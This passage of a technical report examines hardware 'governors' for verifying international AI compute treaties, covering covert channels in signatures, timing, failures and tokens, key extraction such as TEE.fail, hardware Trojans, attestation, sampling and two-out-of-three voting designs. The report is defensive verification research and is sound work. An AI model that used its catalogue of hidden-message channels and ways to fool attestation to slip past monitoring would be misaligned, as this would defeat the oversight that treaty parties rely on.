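Engineers had also chosen RSA for sealed seismic sensors designed to monitor a nuclear test ban. Each sensor would generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that neither side could disown a reading by blaming a defector who knew the key. A governor should also generate its own signing key after it is sealed, so that nobody outside can know the key and use it to read hidden messages.

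A large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures, and Dalrymple wants governors to use cryptography that would survive one. The main quantum-resistant standards accept many different signatures for the same message. Some have a "deterministic" mode, in which the signer calculates a number from the message and the key instead of picking it at random. No outsider can check that the signer did so, and a governor with a hidden function could choose the number some other way.

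A fixed signature may also be easier to attack physically. If an attacker makes a chip sign the same message twice and disturbs the chip during one of the signings, the difference between the two results can sometimes reveal the key. The operator has the physical access needed for such an attack because the chip is in its own building. Fresh randomness makes some of these attacks harder.

Messages could still be hidden in the certificate's text and in the public key. The text must also leave no choice, so its date and serial number have to follow from a rule. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, points out that a signer can hide information in its public key by choosing the key to encode it. Because the key stays the same, it can carry only a limited amount.

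### Random numbers that neither side controls

If the parties need a scheme with random numbers, they can generate those numbers jointly. Desmedt designed a protocol in which the signer first commits to a random number, meaning that it sends a scrambled version that it can't later change. The warden then supplies a number of his own, and the signer has to combine the two. For an ElGamal-type signature, the same idea could work like this:

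1. The governor picks a secret number, a, and sends the operator a hash of w^a.
2. The operator picks its own secret number, b, and sends it to the governor.
3. The governor reveals w^a and signs the certificate using r = a + b.
4. The operator checks the hash, then checks that the x in the signature equals w^a × w^b.

The governor fixed a before it saw b, so it can't steer the signature. The operator learns w^a but can't practically compute a from it, so it doesn't learn the signing key. Even if the governor's designers can predict a, they don't know b. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets already use a protocol of this kind, because a rigged wallet could otherwise leak its owner's key through its signatures.

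The governor can still refuse to finish. It knows the result before it signs, so it could pretend to crash whenever the last bit isn't the one it wants to send. Desmedt accepts that halting can carry one bit but notes that the warden sees it happen. To send one hidden bit per certificate this way, a governor would need an average of two attempts per certificate, and the operator would soon notice.

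### Rewriting messages on the way out

A passive warden only reads messages, while an active warden also changes them. American postal censors acted as active wardens during the Second World War when they moved the hands of watches in parcels and reworded telegrams. One censor reportedly changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram about someone's father, and the recipient wrote back to ask whether the father was dead or deceased.

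Computers can do this more thoroughly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an active warden for the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The warden is mainly meant to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, but an operator that suspects its governors could also use the method.

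Network messages contain padding, port numbers and starting sequence numbers that the sender can choose. The warden sets the padding to zero. It can't set the port and sequence numbers to constants, because an attacker who can predict them may be able to hijack a connection. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that each side's device commit to a list of random values, reveal it and combine it with the other side's list. The warden would use the combined values in strict order, so both sides could check every value it wrote. The devices would generate the lists in advance to avoid delaying traffic. The design has not been tested as a whole.

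A signed certificate is harder to rewrite, since changing even one bit normally makes the signature invalid. A cryptographic reverse firewall, which protects a machine's owner from the machine itself, avoids this problem by using schemes that let an outsider replace the random part of a message without knowing the key.

The main protocol in Desmedt's paper works on this principle. The receiver sends the signer random questions, and the warden multiplies each of the signer's answers by a random number of his own. The receiver is still convinced that the message is genuine, but the multiplication destroys any hidden message. Desmedt suggests that the host country could be the warden in treaty verification. This role suits an operator, which has a strong incentive to erase hidden messages to its rival.

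The protocol convinces the receiver only while it runs, so a counterpart couldn't later show the exchange to a third country as evidence. Desmedt also offers a version with lasting signatures, which he describes as less practical.

### Fixed schedules

A governor that must answer within one millisecond can vary its delay within that limit. If an accomplice could time the answers to the nearest microsecond, the governor could use 1,000 different delays to send about ten bits per answer. The accomplice might be a customer who rents time on the operator's chips.

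The operator can prevent this by holding every answer in a simple buffer and releasing it exactly one millisecond after the request. Every job then waits as long as the slowest one. Certificates could go out at noon each day and always be the same length, even when there is nothing new to report.

A schedule has to fix the amount and order of traffic as well as the timing. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100-gigabit-per-second link that releases its traffic every 10 milliseconds. Each release can hold up to 625,000 small packets, so the number of packets alone could carry about 19 hidden bits per release, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the number and the order, which would leave the opening and closing of connections as the main way to hide a message.

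### One-way links

Dalrymple's data diode would stop a governor from sending anything back over the link that delivers its rules. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the outer end and a detector only at the inner end. Dalrymple wants this option for very dangerous AI systems, so that the equipment securing them doesn't create a way for data to escape. The sender never learns whether a message arrived, so it has to keep repeating the current rules.

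The governor still has to send out its certificate. It could show the certificate on a small screen for the operator's staff to copy, which would prevent messages from being hidden in network headers or precise timing, but not in the signature.

The link also doesn't stop hidden messages from coming in. If the governor receives new rules every ten minutes, it receives 144 signed messages a day, and a signatory could hide the trigger for a kill switch in the random part of any of them. The parties should require single-valued signatures on rule updates too. The counterpart might also send the governor random numbers to sign, as proof that a certificate is fresh, and these numbers could carry hidden messages. Desmedt prevents this by having the warden mix his own random bits into the receiver's questions.

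### What information-flow proofs cover

The specification's two-run clause requires runs that differ only in secret workload data to give identical outputs, including signatures. To prove it, the engineers treat the signing key and the stream of random numbers as the same in both runs. The proof then fails for a governor that hides model weights in its signatures.

A governor that leaks its signing key would pass the two-run test, because both runs use the same key. Varying the key wouldn't help, because an honest design would then fail too, as with Dual EC. Auditors therefore have to inspect the signing routine separately or use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

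The seL4 confidentiality proof covers a different kind of leak, in which one program on the processor learns another's data through the kernel. The proof models the machine as a series of states, each made up of the contents of memory and registers, and leaves out how long each step takes. If the kernel takes 40 steps for one secret and 50 for another but finishes with the same visible contents, the two runs are identical in the proof, though an observer with a clock could tell them apart.

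Programmers can avoid the most obvious timing leaks by never letting a secret decide which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads, and software tools can check this. Timing can still leak a secret if the time an instruction takes depends on its data, and processor manufacturers don't always guarantee that it doesn't.

Power use is harder to model. Two runs can execute the same instructions in the same time and still draw different amounts of current, because storing 32 ones in a register that held zeros switches more transistors than storing zeros again. Engineers can add an estimate of this effect to their model, but they have to measure the real chip to check the estimate.

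Information-flow tracking marks chosen data as secret and follows the mark through a simulation of the hardware design. The design specifies what each wire does in every clock cycle, so this method can in principle detect a secret that affects the timing of a signal. In the OpenTitan work that IEEE Computer Society described, the researchers had to decide which data to protect and where it must not go, so they could have missed a leak through a route they had not listed. This kind of model also leaves out power draw.

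### Channels that remain open

A hidden function can leak information by choosing when a machine fails. Cankaya and colleagues take a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's published training records. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would see about 96 failures a day. If each one cut off an answer at a chosen point, they could carry about 1,000 bits a day, enough for three or four keys. The operator can look for suspicious failure rates but can't forbid failures. A single governor that fails once in several years can reveal very little this way.

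If the governor sits on the data path, it has a much larger channel for hidden messages, because the model's answers pass through it. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the same request can give slightly different tokens when the chip rounds its arithmetic differently. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token can go undetected even when an auditor repeats the computation and compares the results. At that rate, a customer who received 2,560 tokens could collect a 256-bit key.

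Operators may be able to close this channel by running the same request behind governors from two suppliers and investigating any difference in the output. This depends on the model's output being exactly repeatable, which engineers can already achieve on the same hardware with the same software and settings. DeepSeek released code in 2026 that keeps output repeatable even when requests are grouped differently for processing.

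None of these defences covers radio emissions, heat or the power supply. A governor draws little power, but it can delay the accelerator. If thousands of governors held back their jobs in a pattern, each within its one-millisecond allowance, the pattern might be visible in the data centre's electricity use. Dalrymple would surround each chip with a barrier that generates electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise, and argues that it should be possible to list every way a signal could leave a closed volume and block each one. But if the governor repeats its message many times, an observer can reduce the effect of the noise by averaging the repetitions.

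All these defences depend on the operator wanting to stop the leak. A saboteur working for the operator could make the governor leak its signing key to the operator, which could then sign clean certificates whatever its chips had done. The operator reads every certificate first, controls the power supply and can put an antenna beside the chip, so wardens and fixed schedules would not protect the counterpart. The counterpart has to rely on the audit of the code and on evidence that the chip is running the code the two teams audited.

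## Checking that the chip runs the audited code

Once both states have reviewed, rebuilt and formally verified the governor's binary, they can identify it by its hash. The counterpart still doesn't know whether the governors in the operator's data centres are running it. Inspectors can't open a sealed chip to read its memory without setting off the tamper response, so the chip has to report what it has loaded. But the operator, the manufacturer or the factory could have interfered with the key that signs the report or the circuits that produce it.

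### From a secret number to a signed hash

Secure boot makes a chip refuse code without a valid signature, but outsiders can't see whether it did. Measured boot adds a record of what the chip loaded, and attestation sends out that record with a signature. Harack and colleagues mention an existing standard, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which starts from a secret number unique to each chip. For a governor, the process could work like this:

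1. The chip receives or generates its secret number and derives a permanent identity key from it.
2. At each start, code in permanent memory hashes the next program before running it.
3. The chip derives a signing key from the secret number and that hash, signs a certificate for it with the identity key, and locks the secret number away until the next restart.
4. Each program hashes the one that follows it, ending with the kernel and the policy. The chip adds each hash to a register by hashing the register's old value together with the new entry.
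5. The counterpart sends a random number that it has never used before, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
6. The chip signs the random number together with the register's value.
7. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the register with the value it calculated from the jointly built binary.

Software can add to the register but can't reset it. If the operator loads a kernel that counts only half of each job, the chip adds that kernel's hash to the register before the kernel runs. To hide its presence, the kernel would have to add an entry that returns the register to the expected value, and finding one would require breaking the hash function.

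The two sides should generate the random number in step 5 jointly, to keep hidden messages out of it.

### What a correct answer proves

A correct answer shows that a device holding the chip's key loaded these exact bits when it last started, but an operator could still cheat in several ways.

| What the operator does | Why the answer is still correct | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the program in memory after the chip has hashed it | The register records only what the chip measured | Start-up code that hashes and runs the same protected copy, which some versions of Caliptra failed to do |
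| Extracts the key and answers from an ordinary computer | The signature is valid | An enclosure that destroys the key when someone opens it |
| Disconnects the governor from its accelerator | The governor is running the right code | Seals, and inspections of the enclosure |
| Uses accelerators that have no governor | No governor reports on them | A register of chips, and inspections of the building |

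Extracting keys is a practical attack. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge reports. The attack also undermined the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs, because that protection relies partly on the server's processor. A treaty operator trying to extract keys would have far more money and time than these researchers did.

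Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function measures tiny random variations in a material and turns them into a secret. When that material is the enclosure, drilling into it changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer reconstruct its key.

### Who vouches for the key

The counterpart also has to know which public key belongs to which chip. On commercial chips, the manufacturer certifies this. Many attestation systems use trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a processor. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) identifies their reliance on the manufacturer as a serious limitation and adds that they are not secure against physical attack.

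If the manufacturer installs the secret numbers, it can keep copies and use them to sign false reports. It can avoid this suspicion by having each chip generate its own secret number and release only the public key. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots on how to make a trustworthy security chip, lists key generation as a separate step after fabrication, so inspectors could watch it.

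Even if the manufacturer never sees a chip's secret, it can certify a key that belongs to no chip. An ordinary computer with that key could pass as a compliant governor. If an American company made the governors for both sides, China would have to trust it not to do this for the American government.

The two states can remove the manufacturer from this step by recording the keys themselves. Inspectors from both sides could connect their own equipment to each new governor, have it sign a random number, and enter its public key in a joint register. The register would also establish the number of governed chips. From then on, the counterpart would accept only keys in the register.

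Harack and colleagues would follow this with "liveness pings", cryptographic challenges that the verifier sends every few seconds and the hardware must answer. An operator would find it hard to take a governor apart and reassemble it between two pings. The defence fails if the operator has already copied the key, so Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing the hardware in front of inspectors.

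Frequent replies also give the governor more places to hide data. With ten free bits in each signature, a governor that replied every five seconds could leak a 256-bit key in just over two minutes. Pings are safe for the operator only if the signature scheme leaves the governor no free bits. They also conflict with Dalrymple's one-way links, since each ping needs a reply.

### Public logs of approved binaries

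Attestation reports a hash, and someone must decide which hashes to accept. If a manufacturer keeps that list privately, it can add the hash of a special version for one target and remove it afterwards. A transparency log prevents this by making the list public and permanent.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. Changing or deleting any old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level. A log of 50,000 entries has 16 levels, so the proof takes 512 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

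A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to its target and another to everyone else. Two states can catch this by comparing their copies of the root hash, and they could also require both states' signatures on every new root.

Apple runs such a log for Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in Apple's public log can read it. If Apple installed unlisted software on a server, phones would refuse to send that server data.

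Apple also promised to publish the binaries of every production version within 90 days of logging them. It has released the source code of some security components and a tool for running the software on a Mac, and it offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Outsiders can study the binaries that handle users' data, but they can't rebuild all of them from source.

The design shows that attestation and public logs can work together in a large consumer service. But Apple designs the servers' chips, issues their certificates, runs the log and writes the code on the phone that checks it. A treaty would have to divide those jobs between the parties. It should also require each version to be published before it runs, because a 90-day delay could leave a harmful version in use for three months before outsiders saw it.

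Nvidia discloses less. It publishes signed reference values and an open-source program that checks a GPU's attestation against them, so a customer doesn't have to rely on Nvidia's server. But the firmware's source code is closed, so nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild it to see whether it produces the reference hash. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the protection on its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H20, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

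### What an update must pass

An update can undo every earlier check, so it should go through the same checks before any governor activates it.

1. The state proposing the update publishes the new source, identified by its hash, and lists every change.
2. Both teams review the changes and any older code that depends on them.
3. Each state builds the binary and compares hashes.
4. Each state runs its own proof checker on the new binary. Both teams read any change to the specification or the assumptions.
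5. The parties add the hashes of the source, binary, specification and proof to the log. A fixed waiting period then gives outside researchers time to object.
6. The required signatories sign the binary.
7. Each governor checks the signatures, the proof that the binary is in the log, and the version number. It installs the update and reports the new hash at its next attestation.

The governor can do the last step behind a one-way link, because the signatures and the log proof can be sent with the update. Rollback protection would stop the operator from reinstalling an old version. If an update is faulty, the parties can return to the old code by reissuing it under a higher version number.

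This process would take weeks for a change to the kernel, but Dalrymple wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, or up to 52,560 times a year. A log can easily handle that many entries, and a solver can check a short policy in seconds. But people have to judge whether each new rule means what the treaty says, and they can't review code that quickly.

The parties could allow rapid changes only to numbers that the proof already covers. If the engineers prove the kernel correct for every limit between 3,000,000,000 and 5,000,000,000 units, the parties can lower the limit from 4,000,000,000 to 3,500,000,000 using only the signatures and a log entry, with no new review or proof. The governor should also record the kernel and the policy settings in separate registers, so that a new setting doesn't change the kernel's expected hash.

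The parties could prepare for emergencies by reviewing and logging a set of stricter policies in advance. A ten-minute update would then only select one of them by its hash. This covers emergencies that the drafters foresaw. In any other emergency, the parties would have to either wait or accept an unreviewed rule. If that rule was bad, the kernel's fixed limits would contain the damage.

Changing only a program's data can still be unsafe. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file. Its software, which had not changed, misread the file and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A treaty should allow rapid data updates only if the proof covers every value they could contain, and governors should receive them in stages. Otherwise one mistake could disable chips in every data centre at once.

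### Trojans in the circuits

A governor can load the right program and still behave incorrectly if someone has altered its circuits. A hardware Trojan could make a comparison give the wrong answer for one value, or make the chip report the expected hash regardless of what code it had loaded. The proof of the code would remain valid, but it assumes that the processor works as specified.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the threats from design through manufacture and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues summarise three of the attacks that a highly capable adversary could use:

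- Malicious third-party designs. Chip designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and a block could contain a Trojan before the factory sees it. A scan of the finished chip would match the design, because the design itself is bad.
- Dopant-level Trojans. The factory changes the chemistry of existing transistors and adds no parts.
- Die substitution. Someone replaces the silicon chip inside its package, after the inspected version has left the factory.

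A software update can't repair any of them, and each gets past a different check. Reviewing the design doesn't reveal a change made at the factory, and imaging a chip at the factory doesn't reveal that someone replaced it in transit.

Dopant-level Trojans are particularly hard to see because they leave a chip's wiring and visible layout unchanged. Dopants are elements that manufacturers add to silicon in small amounts to control how it conducts. In 2013 researchers showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could permanently fix their outputs. They worked out the attack on paper for a random number generator based on Intel's published design. The generator's output still passed the standard tests, but an attacker would have to try only about 4 billion possibilities instead of 2^128. A governor with that flaw would produce keys that a laptop could guess, much as Dual EC did.

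Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, as saying that there are no openly documented cases of anyone maliciously implanting an exploitable backdoor in a chip. He also said that academic research shows such an attack is very possible, and that hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, since a good Trojan is hard to find and a company that found one might not announce it.

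### What a microscope can miss

Inspectors can grind a chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope, then compare the pictures with the design. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reveals, using existing images of four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips from a library of standard cells that each perform a simple operation, such as reversing a signal.

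In all four libraries, the researchers found cells that do different things but look almost or exactly alike from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs were opposites, so swapping one for the other turns a "yes" into a "no". At 28 nanometres, five pairs matched exactly on the feature the researchers measured, and sharper pictures would not have told them apart. The researchers expect the problem to get worse on more advanced chips.

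They then designed a Trojan for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping three cells in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested the Trojan in simulation and did not manufacture a chip. In a governor, this change would remove the barrier between the policy and the signing key and could let an attacker bypass secure boot.

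Designers can defend against these swaps by forbidding the look-alike cells. In the same work, this increased the 28-nanometre chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The researchers' improved method also found every altered cell that an earlier team had planted in the four chips, though that team had not chosen the swaps that were hardest to see.

Their results assume that the design is honest and that the attacker can only swap cells from the same library. They write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory. They expect uniformly good images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult, though some microscope techniques can show dopants. If one party's government could direct the factory, the parties would have to plan for the stronger attacker.

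### Why leading-edge chips can't be checked afterwards

Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors can't check a finished leading-edge chip. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors can destroy a sample of chips to examine them, but there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean sample doesn't guarantee that the chips the operator uses are clean.

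Researchers are working on alternatives. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, mentions infrared imaging combined with the chip's built-in test circuits, and an X-ray method called ptychography, which it describes as expensive. Dorschel and colleagues say non-destructive methods so far either need a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), the strongest methods take so much time, equipment and skill that laboratories usually apply them only to small samples, high-risk batches or chips already under suspicion.

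If the governor sits on the accelerator's only data path, inspectors need to check only the governor and the enclosure.

### How many chips to sample

If inspectors can examine only some governors, they should choose them at random. If someone has altered a share p of the chips and inspectors examine k chips, each chip examined has a probability 1 − p of being unaltered, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

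If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered chip. This chance hardly depends on how many chips exist, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 25,000.

This assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If they notice only half of the Trojans they look at, the effective p falls to 0.5%, and the chance of finding one in 300 checks drops to 78%. If the Trojan is invisible under their microscope, no number of checks will find it.

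Sampling works well against a bypass that needs many chips. Suppose the operator in the compute-limit example wants to exceed its limit of 10^26 operations by 10% within a year. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^22 in a year, so the operator would need about 320 ungoverned accelerators. That is 1.3% of its 25,000 chips, and 300 checks would find at least one with a probability of about 98%. Exceeding the limit by 1% would take only 32 altered chips, and the probability that 300 checks find at least one would fall to about a third.

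Sampling fails when one altered chip is enough to compromise the system. If one chip in 25,000 is altered, checking 300 has a 1.2% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to destroy 23,750 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Harack and colleagues give the example of a pod, a group of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data inside one security boundary, where a single altered part could give an outsider access to everything. A governor that adds up the others' counts and signs the total would also be a valuable target, as would any chip holding a key that all the governors share. The parties can reduce this risk by giving each governor its own key and having several governors calculate the total.

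A Trojan is easier to find if the attacker alters the master pattern from which the factory prints every chip. All the chips then contain it, so examining one is enough if the inspector can see the Trojan.

The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose or be able to swap them afterwards. The Flashbots forum discussion sketches a protocol that registers every chip, uses public random numbers to assign chips to inspectors, and includes some altered chips to test whether the inspectors are competent and honest. Its participants hadn't settled what should happen if an inspector misses a planted Trojan or reports one in a chip that was supposed to be clean. They suggested doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

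Ansari argues that treaty hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, which aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. Random sampling can meet that standard for a compute limit, because large-scale cheating needs many chips, but not for a stolen key, because one successful theft may do all the damage.

### Older and simpler chips

The parties could make the governor simple enough to inspect completely. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, all large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its designers could not have planned to sabotage a treaty decades later. Old chips can still be counterfeit, so inspectors would have to check the specific chips they use.

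*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further and uses no processor in its measuring equipment. The signal passes through about 500 separate components, such as resistors and common transistors, and inspectors can X-ray, cut open or electrically test each one. According to the study, current techniques can't rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors at about 50 nanometres. The study also acknowledges that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping.

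A 6502 could make the governor's basic decision by comparing, subtracting and adding 32-bit numbers. This would take a few dozen instructions, or about a fifth of a millisecond at the chip's original speed of one megahertz. The 6502 couldn't handle the data path, because even if it encrypted one byte per cycle, it would be 900,000 times too slow for the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100 exchanges over its fast links. It also has no protected storage for a key.

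A chip with 90-nanometre features might be a reasonable compromise for the kernel and the signing key. It could run modern cryptography, and inspectors could photograph sampled copies and forbid look-alike cells. The fast encryption circuits would probably still need a more advanced chip, which inspectors couldn't check as well. Harack and colleagues expect inspectable chips to be slower and call for research on how complex a chip can be before inspection stops working.

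### Chips that the parties configure themselves

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of many identical logic cells that the buyer connects after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Petrie and Aarne list it as an option for the governor because the parties can audit the file publicly, and because the regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The parties can also load different configurations that do the same job, so a factory that wanted to sabotage the limit check wouldn't know which cells would perform it.

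An FPGA makes a factory Trojan harder to target at a particular design, but it doesn't remove the need to trust the factory. It still contains fixed circuits, including the one that loads the configuration, and a Trojan there could affect any design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* groups FPGAs with the chips that inspectors can't fully check. An FPGA also adds the risk that the operator will replace the configuration. In 2020 researchers found an unfixable flaw, Starbleed, that let them decrypt and alter the protected configuration files of a widely used family of FPGAs.

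### Watching the chips being made

If inspectors can't check a finished chip, they could watch its production. Engineers from both states would confirm that the factory received the agreed design, compare the master patterns with it, and follow the chips through packaging and delivery. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would allow this for the most advanced chips, because companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them, would have to reveal trade secrets. Older manufacturing technology involves fewer trade secrets, which is another reason to use it for the governor.

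Inspectors in the factory would still need a way to compare the product with the design. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list checking that a scan of a chip's layout matches its source design as an open research problem. They call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for security features built into AI chips, and they expect such technical checks to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

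Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining methods and spending the most on the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. They also propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share factory data while protecting commercial secrets. For governors, the most valuable targets would be the chips that sign totals or hold shared keys. Inspectors could supervise the production of those few from start to finish and randomly sample the rest.

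## Designs in which neither side relies on the other's code

Even if two states inspect the factory and sample the finished governors, each still depends on circuits that the other may have altered. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya urges researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya argues that microscopes may miss Trojans, and that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust but failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

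The exception for minimal chips allows a kernel and signing key on a small, older chip, so Cankaya's objection applies most strongly to the fast circuits on the data path.

A state has better reason to trust a processor that it designed and made at home. Engineers can therefore give each side its own processor and act on a result only when the processors agree. They could do this on the governed device or at the edge of the data centre.

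### Two governors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which everything passes through two security processors that follow the same specification, each designed and made by a different bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. For example, each accelerator in a Chinese data centre could carry an American governor and a Chinese one, both following the compute-limit specification.

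- Bypass: The counter stands at 3,999,999,990 and a job of size 11 arrives. A sabotaged Chinese governor allows it, but the American one refuses, so the job doesn't run.
- Leak: The American governor hides model weights in a certificate's serial number. The Chinese governor produces the correct serial number, so the certificates differ and neither leaves the device.
- Kill switch: A permitted job of size 1,234,567,891 arrives and the American governor refuses it. The Chinese governor allows it, the answers differ and the device locks down, which is what the saboteur wanted.

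Aarne and Petrie write that each component would block the use of backdoors in the other. This is true of bypasses and of leaks through the compared outputs, but either component could still act as a kill switch by disagreeing with the other. A third country that bought such chips would be exposed to kill switches from both blocs.

The specification fixes the right answer for every c and n, so the operator could at least use a log of the two numbers to prove which governor was wrong. The manufacturer could still blame a broken part, and the chip would stay locked in the meantime.

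Honest governors can disagree too. If a power cut stops one of them from recording a job of size 5, its counter reads 3,999,999,985 while the other's reads 3,999,999,990. When a job of size 12 arrives, one allows it and the other refuses. The parties would need a safe procedure to make the counters match again, and that procedure would need its own audit.

Signatures complicate the comparison, because two governors with different keys can't produce identical signatures. Each could instead sign the same text and check the other's signature before the device releases either. If the signature scheme left the signer no free choice, neither governor could hide data in its signature. A governor could still reveal one bit by disagreeing on purpose, if an outsider noticed that the chip had stopped as a result.

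The parties could reverse the rule and run a job if either governor allows it. This would defeat a kill switch present in only one governor, but a bypass in either governor would work. With only two governors, the device can't determine from a split vote which one is wrong.

### Adding a third governor

A third governor can break the tie. With two-out-of-three voting, the device runs a job if at least two governors allow it and releases a certificate only if at least two produce the same text. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use redundant computers, though Cankaya notes that engineers typically design them to survive faults, not attacks.

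| Arrangement | Bypass in one governor | Leak by one governor | Kill switch in one governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governor | Works | Works | Works |
| Two that must agree | Fails | Fails, except for one bit per deliberate disagreement | Works |
| Two out of three | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Both blocs must trust the maker of the third governor not to side with the other bloc. If that maker secretly helped the counterpart, their two governors could stop the operator's chips, and if it helped the operator, their two governors could approve forbidden jobs. If one governor breaks, the remaining two must both agree, so either of their makers can halt the device until someone replaces the broken one.

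Both blocs would also have to trust the circuit that counts the votes. For a one-bit answer, it needs only a few logic gates, so engineers could build it from parts large enough to inspect. The circuit would need a tamper-proof enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

In one illustration, adding a second processor raises overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. At the same rate, a third would raise it to about 15%.

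Redundancy works only if the governors fail in different ways. If all three ran the program that stores its numbers in 32 bits, all three would approve the job that makes the sum wrap around. Cankaya would therefore build redundant computers from independently sourced parts and have them share little code. This conflicts with having everyone review, rebuild and prove correct a single reference implementation, because each bloc would have to write and audit its own program. A flaw in the shared specification, such as rounding job sizes down, would still affect every governor.

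### Why one bloc can't build the other's governor

A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to build the equipment that restrains the other, since it has a strong incentive to make that equipment hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for tamper-proof enclosures, with America making them for Chinese chips and China making them for American chips. The operator could keep the maker away from the finished chips, so the maker would have little chance to use a backdoor in the enclosure.

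They reject the idea for the governor because a deliberate flaw, for example in the mechanism for the operating licences that a chip needs to keep running, could let the governor's maker restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Keeping the maker away from the chips wouldn't help much, because the governor has to accept licences and rule updates from outside, and any of these could trigger the flaw. If the operator built its own governor, the counterpart would have to worry about a bypass.

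### Recording traffic at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose the Secure Gateway Device, which records the data entering and leaving the building without modifying the accelerators. It relies on optical splitters, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. A splitter contains no electronics, and inspectors can check it with a microscope.

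1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway. An active warden inside it rewrites packet headers and fixes the timing, using random numbers that both sides generate together.
2. A processor that the counterpart trusts hashes each group of packets.
3. The operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on to the counterpart at times of its own choosing, so that the processor can't signal through timing or changes in the light.
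4. Splitters copy the line before and after the operator's equipment. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that nothing else has left. The counterpart's processor confirms that the operator hasn't changed any hash.
5. The operator stores the traffic, and the counterpart stores the hashes.

Each side can check everything the other's processors send, so neither has to trust them. The hashes commit the operator to a record that it can't later alter.

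Sending only hashes doesn't always keep the traffic secret. Language models often send their answers one token at a time in a standard wrapper. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the counterpart could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could recover meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together.

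### Re-running a sample of the work

The counterpart later picks hashes at random and asks the operator to produce the traffic they were computed from. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

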